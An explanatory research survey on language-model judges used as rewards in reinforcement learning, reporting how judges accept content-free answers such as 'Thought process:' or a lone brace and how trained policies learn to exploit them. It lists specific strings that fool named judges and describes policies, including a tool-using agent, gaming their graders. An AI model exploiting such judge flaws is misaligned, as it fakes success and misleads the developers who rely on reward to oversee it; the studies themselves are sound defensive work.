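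*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes another accidental discovery, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. A team was training Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tracking its accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions. Around step 400, its judged accuracy jumped from about 5% to about 95%, but only 6.7% of the accepted answers contained the reference answer. The policy had adopted a style with headings, bullet points and bold type, so these answers were not empty, but almost all of them were wrong. Three other policies and runs with other mixtures of rewards showed nothing unusual, so a developer who had tried only those would have had no reason to distrust the judge.

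### Ten answers without content

After the collapse, Zhao and colleagues tested a range of judges on ten answers that contain nothing about the question. Four are a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three are the English openers "Solution", "Thought process:" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The other three are the word for "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

They combined every one of these answers with every question in five test sets:

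- GSM8K, 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems
- MATH, 5,000 high-school problems
- AIME, 933 problems from an American mathematics competition, set between 1983 and 2024
- Multi-subject RLVR, 6,000 factual and commonsense questions from many fields
- NaturalReasoning, of which they used 5,000 open-ended questions

That makes 182,520 verdicts per judge. The prompt for general-purpose models contained the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer, with instructions to compare only the final answers and to reply "no" if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Judges that other teams had trained for grading received their usual prompts. None of the ten answers can be correct, so the share that a judge accepts is its false-positive rate for such answers.

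The next table gives the average rate over all answers and test sets, and the worst rate for any one answer on any one test set. The last column shows the judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
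| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier (trained for grading) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Multi-sub RM (trained for grading) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |

Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human judgments, which is almost perfect agreement on the scale introduced earlier, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Qwen2.5-7B agreed less well with people but accepted far fewer empty answers. Multi-sub RM and GPT-4o had nearly the same kappa, but GPT-4o's false-positive rate was 13 times as high.

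The kappas come from 500 real answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 100 from each test set. Five of the researchers graded these answers by majority vote. Ordinary model answers rarely consist of a lone colon, so a sample like this contains few or no empty answers. Even if five of the 500 had been empty and Qwen2.5-72B had accepted two thirds of those, its agreement rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point.

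The averages also hide how much each judge's acceptance rate varies with the string and the question set. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6% of the problems, a colon for 24.4% and a comma for 0.3%. General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the competition problems but "Solution" on 0.1% of them. Claude 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems and on practically none of the multi-subject questions. A developer who tested a judge with a few strings on one set of questions could easily miss the combination that produces false positives.

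Blocking these ten answers would not stop judges from accepting similar ones. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on six phrases that resemble the English openers, and it accepted them on 26.3% of the grade-school problems on average, and on 50.0% for "Let's do this step by step". Researchers often use GPT-4o as the reference when they check a weaker judge, and this check can miss empty answers that both models accept.

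### Does the judge solve the problem itself?

Zhao and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why a judge accepts a full stop as correct even when its prompt contains the correct answer. They base it partly on how the error rate changes with the judge's size, which they tested in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model accepted the fewest empty answers, but its agreement with people was so low (a kappa of 0.10) that it was useless as a judge. The error rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

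They hypothesize that the cause differs with model size. The smallest model detects only literal differences between two texts and mostly outputs "no". Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters detect rough similarity but can't check the details, so they output "yes" too often. Models with 7 or 14 billion can compare the texts properly. The largest models tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. If the two match, they output "yes" regardless of what the policy wrote. The researchers had seen Claude 4 do this occasionally, and other models more rarely.

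*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) lends some support to the idea that judges may accept empty answers because they rely on their own beliefs about the correct answer. It examined judges that look for unsupported statements without access to the source text. The judge flagged 20% of correct answers as faulty when it saw only the answer, and 54% when it also saw the question. The paper suggests that the question brought out the judge's own belief about the answer, which the judge then used as a reference. These errors were false alarms, the opposite of accepting an empty answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also examines judges whose own knowledge leads to errors when the prompt supplies a reference answer.

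#### Removing the question

If a judge accepts empty answers because it solves the question itself, it should stop accepting them when the question isn't in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained only the policy's answer and the reference answer. The table shows the average false-positive rates for the ten answers.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
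|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The effect is large in mathematics, and Zhao and colleagues call it a partial validation of their hypothesis. But Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty answers on NaturalReasoning. It had not seen the questions, so it could not have been solving them, and those errors must have another cause.

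The improvement in mathematics has other possible explanations. For example, without the question, the prompt contains little besides two short texts, so the difference between "Solution" and "432" may be harder to overlook. The test therefore shows that the question contributes to the error, but not how.

Without the question, a judge sometimes cannot recognise that two answers are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues recommend omitting the question for mathematics and advise caution elsewhere.

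#### Reasoning and voting

Zhao and colleagues also had four judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, sampled five verdicts for each answer and took the majority. The next table covers the three mathematics sets, from easiest to hardest. Each cell gives the false-positive rate for an immediate verdict, then the rate with reasoning and voting. For the Llama models on AIME, the rates with reasoning and voting (7.9% and 57.4%) are averages calculated from the published rates for single answers.

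| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8%, 87.6% | 22.1%, 51.6% | 3.9%, 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6%, 95.5% | 78.7%, 81.0% | 54.0%, 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1%, 77.9% | 85.6%, 42.5% | 82.0%, 7.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4%, 96.7% | 87.7%, 82.8% | 89.1%, 57.4% |

Reasoning and voting did not reliably stop judges from accepting empty answers. They made Qwen2.5-7B nearly seven times as likely to accept an empty answer to a grade-school problem. On the multi-subject questions, they reduced Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 9.0% to 34.6%. The experiment introduced reasoning and voting together, so their effects can't be separated.

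These figures are still the best evidence for the hypothesis, although Zhao and colleagues don't use them that way. With reasoning, all four judges accepted most empty answers on the easiest problems and far fewer on the hardest. The two small judges accepted more than three quarters on GSM8K and fewer than a tenth on AIME. One would expect this if the judges solved each problem themselves and accepted the empty answer when their own solution matched the reference answer, since small models can solve grade-school problems but few competition problems.

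#### Where the hypothesis falls short

The immediate verdicts fit the self-solving explanation much less well. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0% of the empty answers to competition problems, although it could not have solved more than a few of the problems. It was also almost as easy to fool as the 70-billion-parameter version, so the increase in errors with size in the Qwen family may not hold for other models. Claude 4, the model in which the researchers had observed self-solving, accepted 4.7% on the easiest set and 28.2% on the hardest, although it should be much better at solving the easy problems.

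The wording of an empty answer can affect how often a judge accepts it. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space for 17.9% of the problems and the word "Solution" for 90.9%, although the problems and reference answers were identical. Wording mattered little on GSM8K, where the same judge's acceptance rates for the ten empty answers all lay between 77% and 91%. If the judge ignored the empty answer and compared the reference with its own solution, the wording should not matter on either benchmark.

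A judge that has to reply with a single yes or no also has no room to write out a solution. It may instead reply yes because the reference answer is plausible for the question. This weaker version of the hypothesis would explain why the question matters and why a judge can accept answers to problems it can't solve, but not the effect of the wording. The prompt placed the reference answer directly after the policy's answer, so an opener followed by the reference might look like a solution that ends in the right result. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether the order of the two matters.

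A more direct test would replace the reference answer with a wrong one. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should then reject the empty answer, while a judge lenient toward openers should still accept it. Zhao and colleagues report no such test and leave the mechanism to future work. For now, self-solving is a good explanation for judges that reason about easy mathematics, but at most a partial explanation for the rest.

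### Why another test found far fewer errors

Qwen2.5-72B was one of the most robust judges in a test by Huang and colleagues, who counted how many worthless answers each judge accepted. The test used 471 mathematics problems and 13 types of worthless answer. Some types were empty or meaningless, such as lone symbols and random characters. Others contained a claim to be correct, instructions to the judge or an imitation of a system message. The researchers drew one example of each type at random for each problem, which made 6,123 answers in total.

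| Judge | Average over 13 types | Lone symbols | Most effective type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 44.4% | 77.9% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained for grading) | 18.8% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 18.9% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I (trained for grading) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

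Larger general-purpose Qwen models mostly accepted fewer of these answers, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' test the largest were among the worst. Models specialised in mathematics were much more vulnerable than general ones of the same size. Training for grading had opposite effects in different judges. Huang and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model in the table to grade more accurately, and the resulting judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, accepted more worthless answers than the original. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted almost none.

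Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of the empty answers in Zhao and colleagues' study and 1.2% of the worthless answers in Huang and colleagues' study. According to their appendix, Huang and colleagues gave judges without special training a prompt that omitted the question. They also describe pairing each answer with the original problem, so the paper is not entirely clear on this. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the three mathematics sets fell to between 0.0% and 2.8%, close to Huang and colleagues' figure. For this judge, the missing question could account for nearly all of the difference between the studies.

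However, it does not protect judges in general. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, repeated the test on the same 471 problems with Huang and colleagues' prompt. Without seeing the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted an opening brace, "{", on 69% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 86%, although the prompt tells the judge to reject nonsensical answers. The same judge with the same prompt was 98.7% accurate on 1,000 ordinary answers, half of them wrong.

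The 69% and the 8.3% that Huang and colleagues measured for lone symbols can both be right if Qwen2.5-7B accepts the brace and rejects most other symbols. Huang and colleagues averaged over several randomly drawn symbols, while Lyu and colleagues tested the brace by itself. Lyu and colleagues also found that the rate for a single string can differ from the average for its type by up to 67 percentage points.

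The choice of strings may therefore explain part of the gap between the two earlier studies, since Huang and colleagues' 13 types include no openers such as "Thought process:". The studies also differed in that Zhao and colleagues' main prompt demanded a one-word verdict, while Huang and colleagues' judges could reason first. In Zhao and colleagues' study, reasoning first made Qwen2.5-7B much worse at grading mathematics. When Qwen2.5-7B was not shown the question, it accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of the MATH problems with one prompt and on 86% of a different set of problems with the other. Neither team tried Qwen2.5-72B with the other's prompt and strings, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

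#### What judges write when they fail

Huang and colleagues also print the reasoning of R1-Distill-Verifier in two cases where it accepted a worthless answer, and neither looks like self-solving. In one, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy had answered with only an opening brace. The judge attributed the reference's 0.3 to the policy, describing the policy's answer as {0.3}, a set containing that number. It then treated a single-element set as equivalent to its element and marked the answer correct.

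In the other case, the policy wrote a long string of random characters. The judge began its reasoning by copying the string, then stopped and labeled the two answers equivalent without giving a reason.

Two cases from one small model suggest that judges can accept empty answers for more than one reason. A judge may compare the reference answer with its own solution instead of the policy's answer, or it may fill a gap in the policy's answer with the reference and then find that the two agree. If so, deleting the question would help against only the first error, because the reference answer would still be in the prompt. The evidence is weak, both because there are only two cases and because a judge's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what determined its verdict.

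### Judges released in 2026

Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced many of them. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues published results for two open models released that year, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 14 strings, one for each of Huang and colleagues' types plus "Thought process:". They gave both models the prompt without the question, and switched off the mode in which Qwen3.6 reasons at length before replying.

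| String | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening brace | 84.7% | 0% |
| "Thought process:" | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Imitation of a system message | 0.6% | 0% |
| "True" | 0% | 0.4% |

Qwen3.8-27B accepted its most successful string on about 7 of the 471 problems, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the brace on about 399. Both models come from the same developer and year, so a recent release date is weak evidence that a judge lacks this flaw. Lyu and colleagues chose models small enough to run alongside training on a single graphics processor, so their results don't show how the largest current models would do.

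Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's false-positive rate over all 14 strings is only about 6%, less than half of GPT-4o's average on Zhao and colleagues' ten strings. This low average is misleading because almost all of the false positives come from one symbol, and a policy that happened to produce that symbol would earn the reward on five problems out of six.

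## Why a high agreement rate does not prevent exploitation

Developers usually measure a judge's agreement rate before training, on answers that ordinary models wrote. The rate is an average, so rare types of answer barely affect it. Training then makes an answer more likely whenever the judge scores it above the rest of its group, including wrong answers that the judge overrates. As these answers become more common, the judge makes more mistakes, even though it has not changed.

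A judge can also lose accuracy without any exploitation as the models it grades improve, probably because better models' mistakes are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test outside reinforcement learning in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 97% of ordinary answers, whether they are correct or not, and the policy answers 40% of questions correctly. The policy's mean reward is

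0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.406

The policy also writes an answer with no content, such as a lone colon, once in 10,000 samples, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Counting these answers lowers the agreement rate from 97% to 96.99%. A developer who checked 1,000 sampled answers by hand would have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them.

| Policy | Mean reward | Correct answers | Agreement rate |
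|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.406 | 40% | 97% |
| Writes a colon half the time | 0.653 | 20% | 53.5% |
| Always writes a colon | 0.900 | 0% | 10% |

A policy would have to be right about 93% of the time to earn 0.9 by solving problems, and one that solved every problem would earn 0.97. A policy that can solve only 40% of the problems can't reach that accuracy at will, but it can write a colon every time.

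With 256 answers per training step, the colon appears about once every 39 steps. If the judge accepts it along with two other answers in a group of eight, all three get an advantage of +1.29, and the update makes the colon slightly more likely. Its exposure (how often the policy writes it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it) is 0.00009, so a short training run might end before the policy learns to exploit it.

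The reward doesn't reveal the problem, because it rises in either case. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which reward rises while correctness falls. Let p be the share of answers that the judge accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the judge never rejects a correct answer, the policy is correct in p × (1 − q) of cases, and this falls when

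p × (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (rate at which p rises)

In the example, p rises from 41% to 65% by the time half the answers are colons, but q rises from 4% to 70%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no program can detect wrong answers that the judge accepted from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict and probability, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were correct. Someone who reads the answers can tell that a policy that writes only colons is failing, but only because they know that a colon does not answer the question, and the record doesn't contain that information.

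### What a drift penalty can prevent

The drift penalty described earlier lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting model. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about the best possible policy under such a penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers to the same prompt get the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. For example, if a correct answer starts out 4,000 times as likely as a colon and the judge accepts both, it remains 4,000 times as likely.

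This protects prompts that the starting model often solves. The next table shows the case where the judge accepts only the correct answer and the colon, and the colon starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on every prompt.

| How often the starting model solves the prompt | Colon's share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 0.025% |
| 1% of the time | 1% |
| Once in 100,000 attempts | 91% |

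On the last prompt, the colon was ten times as likely as a correct answer before training, and the penalty preserves that ratio too. Real judges also accept some ordinary wrong answers, which makes the problem worse on hard prompts. If the judge accepts 3% of these wrong answers, nearly all the accepted answers to a hard prompt are wrong even before training.

A stronger penalty can keep the colon rare even on the hardest prompts, but it also limits how much the model learns to answer correctly. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the colon's share of answers to the last prompt from 64% to 1.5%, and would also cut the share of correct answers after training from 99% to 60% on the prompt that the model starts out solving 1% of the time. The formula contains only the reward and the starting probability, so the penalty affects a rare correct answer and a rare exploit in the same way. Gao, Schulman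 and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true quality first rose and then fell as they trained against a learned reward model, and that a drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

The formula describes an ideal end point and treats every prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns on one prompt changes its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 problems, the checker accepted the correct product and one particular wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's false-positive rate.

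Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem rewarded a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because each wrong answer was rejected on the other 63 problems, which pushed its probability down. When all 64 problems rewarded the same wrong answer, the share after training averaged 16%, and true accuracy was 84%, compared with 97% when the wrong answers differed. One bad run out of ten raised that average heavily, and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own parameters.

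These runs had no drift penalty, so they don't show how well one would have worked. But they suggest that content-free answers are especially dangerous, because a judge that accepts just a colon as an answer tends to accept it on many prompts. A policy that learns to answer hard prompts this way could then start doing the same on prompts it used to solve.

The policy that collapsed to "Thought process:" had only a small drift penalty. Lyu and colleagues used no such penalty, and in their main experiments policies exploited judges on hard prompts, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, but not on easy prompts, which it solved 76% of the time. Difficulty therefore matters even without a penalty, because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the other answers in its group fail.

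### Huang and colleagues' training runs

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a more accurate judge can be a worse reward. They first measured the precision of rule-based checkers for mathematics (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and their recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted). On answers from a strong reasoning model, three widely used checkers had a precision of about 99% or higher. Their recall was lower, and fell to 78% for one checker on Skywork-OR1, a set of difficult problems. Recall also tended to be lower on answers from stronger models, which take more varied forms on hard questions.

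Hugging Face's checker, which the researchers used in training, was better than that on mathematics. Its recall was 0.94 on the problem set DeepScaleR and 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, but only 0.47 on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions. Their hybrid system passes the checker's rejections to a judge.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts per step and no drift penalty. The next table shows the resulting accuracy in percent. The first two columns give the average across six mathematics tests at the best point of each run. The third gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test.

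| Source of the reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Checker and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Checker and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Checker and R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

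Adding an ordinary small judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, raised the result on DeepScaleR from 55.0 to 57.3. The researchers made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning this judge on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that matched GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the checker had rejected.

Training with the improved judge went normally for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, the reference judge, rated the policy's answers much lower. The policy had learned to write a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long strings of meaningless text. Accuracy on the mathematics tests then collapsed. The figure of 55.6 comes from the best point of the run, so it understates the damage.

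The same happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions, where the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training. GPT-4o can also accept empty answers, as the previous section showed, but this can't explain the result, because it would make the gap between the two rewards look smaller than it was.

The accuracy of the complete reward system, including the rule-based checker, did not show that it could be exploited. On ordinary answers to DeepScaleR problems, the system that the policy exploited had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3%. The system with the original judge had a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 96.8%.

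The original judge was also vulnerable, accepting about 24% of the lone symbols submitted as answers in the test described earlier. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw. Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies first fine-tuned to produce such answers occasionally. On hard prompts, the policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original judge in one, although R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

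A run with xVerify-3B, a larger version of the xVerify judge from the previous section, had no such problem. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge's throughout, and the policy's accuracy on competition problems was highest in the final steps. This is a single run, but the result is consistent with the judge's very low false-positive rate for worthless answers.

Accuracy still matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But even an accurate judge may have a flaw that the policy can exploit.

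### The case for imperfect judges

Other research finds that training tolerates many errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs, with unit tests supplying the reward. With a set probability, they swapped all the passes and failures for a whole group of answers. They then measured how well the policy did on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests.

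| Groups with reversed results | Best score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0.599 |

Before training, the model scored 0.487. Averaging two late measurements instead of taking the best score also gave a loss of less than 1 percentage point at noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Even at 50%, where the test results carry no information on average, the policy improved, partly because it still received an uncorrupted penalty for answers without a code block.

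Training can tolerate reversed rewards when whole groups are reversed together, because the average update still points in the right direction. Reversing every reward in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one. At 30%, the policy gets 40% of the usual signal, and the mistaken updates partly cancel out over many steps. Errors on individual answers did more harm than whole-group reversals. The best score was 0.864 when the researchers independently reversed the results of 10% of answers, and 0.854 when they reversed 10% of single test results.

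#### Random and systematic errors

Whether these results apply to judges depends on the type of error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on what the answer says. With purely random errors,

expected reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true reward

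where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and the true reward is 1 or 0. For the judge in the worked example, this is 0.03 + 0.94 × true reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant 0.03, and the factor 0.94 only weakens the signal slightly. Every wrong answer has the same 3% chance of a reward, so the policy can raise its expected reward only by being right more often.

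This assumption fails for the colon, because the judge accepts it far more often than other wrong answers. A judge that errs at random on 3% of answers has the same agreement rate as one that errs on 3% because it always accepts a particular phrase.

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so no particular answer could reliably earn an undeserved reward. Although their paper's title is broader than its evidence, they state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots, and they do not claim that training is robust to persistent biases.

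Plesner and colleagues also made two runs with real judges, which had to predict whether a program would pass its tests without running it. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's reward kept rising. They caution that a single run per judge can't show that the policy exploited a specific flaw. Still, these runs are the closest part of the study to using judges as reward, and their results are less reassuring than those for random errors.

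To compare the two types of error directly, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and built one error at a time into an otherwise perfect checker.

| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, mostly the same final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, about the same final level |
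| Accepts numbers close to the right one | Stalls below the level of normal training |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls below the level of normal training |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to almost zero |

Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker.

The two words had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" still went on to solve the problem, mostly correctly. Those that learned to write "python" were rewarded for producing program code and making up its output, which taught them to stop doing arithmetic.

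Systematic false negatives did much less harm than false positives, because the policy could learn to avoid them. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, which was nearly all of them at the start, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving. The other inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. False positives are more harmful because they reward the policy for wrong answers, which reduces its incentive to try different ones.

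The error rate before training poorly predicted the outcome. The checker that accepted nearby numbers had a false-positive rate close to 100% by about step 50, because the policy had learned to give approximate answers. The researchers then narrowed the error so that the checker accepted nearby numbers only on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate, but the policy ended up worse, apparently because it now learned to guess too high or too low. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' multiplication task, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

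But some systematic errors do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined naturally occurring flaws that make unit tests accept certain incorrect programs every time. The paper found that these flaws raised the training reward by about 8 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2, and that the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy cannot learn a general exploit from a flaw that affects only certain programs for certain tasks.

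Training also tolerates random errors only up to a point. Gupta and Joshi report that training collapsed for Llama 3.1 8B when 30% of the rewards were wrong, while a Qwen model still did well at 40%. Results with Qwen models may be misleadingly good, since training one on completely random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 21 points. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested checkers with controlled flaws and found that claims that training tolerates noise held only under certain conditions. It also found that overly lenient checkers did more damage than overly strict ones for the same amount of error.

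The argument for using imperfect judges therefore holds when their errors are random, or when they are systematic but the policy can't trigger them. It doesn't apply to a judge that reliably accepts a wrong answer the policy can produce on almost any prompt, and the judges in the previous section had this flaw.

### Reports from developers

Most published evidence comes from fairly small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. It is much harder to say how often the large models behind commercial products exploit their graders in production training.

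*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a test for AI agents that use software tools, reports a case of exploitation during training. The test's developers ran reinforcement learning experiments with its grading system as the reward. Part of that system was a judge that assessed text the agent wrote, such as messages. On search tasks, where success normally requires only one such piece of writing, the agent learned to insert increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge to accept wrong results. The developers added a check on writing style and saw no further exploitation in later experiments.

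This was an experiment, not the training of a released product, but it shows that exploits are not always empty or short, and a filter for blank answers would have missed this one.

A 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that reward hacking in production training generalized into broader misalignment. Reward hacking covers gaming any type of grader, including language-model judges. The harm may therefore extend beyond the tasks on which a model learns to game its grader.

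## Which flaws a policy finds, and how soon

A judge can have many flaws, but a policy usually exploits only one or two of them in a training run. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, for example, both small judges accepted lone symbols, but the policy exploited only one of the judges. Tests of the judge alone can't explain such differences, because the policy has to write a bad answer before the judge can reward it. Lyu and colleagues tested whether measuring both the judge and the policy before training predicts which flaw the policy will exploit first.

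### Exposure

Training reinforces a wrong answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. The number of rewards that a pattern of wrong answers can expect to earn in one training step is therefore

exposure per step = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Lyu and colleagues' policies generated 256 answers per step. If 4% of these follow a certain pattern and the judge accepts it 63% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 rewarded answers per step. If a second pattern appears in only 0.3% of the answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, its exposure is about 0.7. A test of the judge would rank the second pattern as the more serious flaw, but the policy would earn about nine times as many rewards from the first.

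In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over. The first pattern is well above that level, and the second is well below it. The lone colon in the previous section's worked example would have an exposure of about 0.02.

### Testing the prediction

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, hardly ever writes such answers on its own. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 of its answers for the 14 patterns they had used to test judges and found 19 instances. Exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them.

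They therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy before reinforcement learning. The training set was 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, some of which they replaced with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the set. They made three starting policies and rotated these shares among the patterns, so that each pattern had each share once. This changed a pattern's propensity but not a judge's false-positive rate for it, so they could separate the two effects.

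Lyu and colleagues trained all three policies against each of four judges, once on hard prompts and once on easy prompts, for 24 runs. They also trained the policies against three further judges on hard prompts only, for nine more runs. Three control runs used a policy without seeded patterns. Every run lasted 300 steps. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks.

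Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. The next table shows how often the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, false-positive rate or propensity. The last column, which covers the 24 runs with the first four judges, gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. An uninformative score would get 0.5.

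| Measure taken before training | Highest for the first exploited pattern | Exploited pattern scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate does nearly as well as exposure in the last column, probably because judges reject many of the patterns almost every time, and those can't be exploited however high their propensity. It is much worse at predicting which of several accepted patterns is exploited first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

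The level of 1.92 is the lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in the main runs, so by definition no pattern below it took over in them. Lyu and colleagues found this level with the first four judges, and a better test is how well it worked with the other three, where it correctly indicated whether exploitation occurred in 8 of 9 runs.

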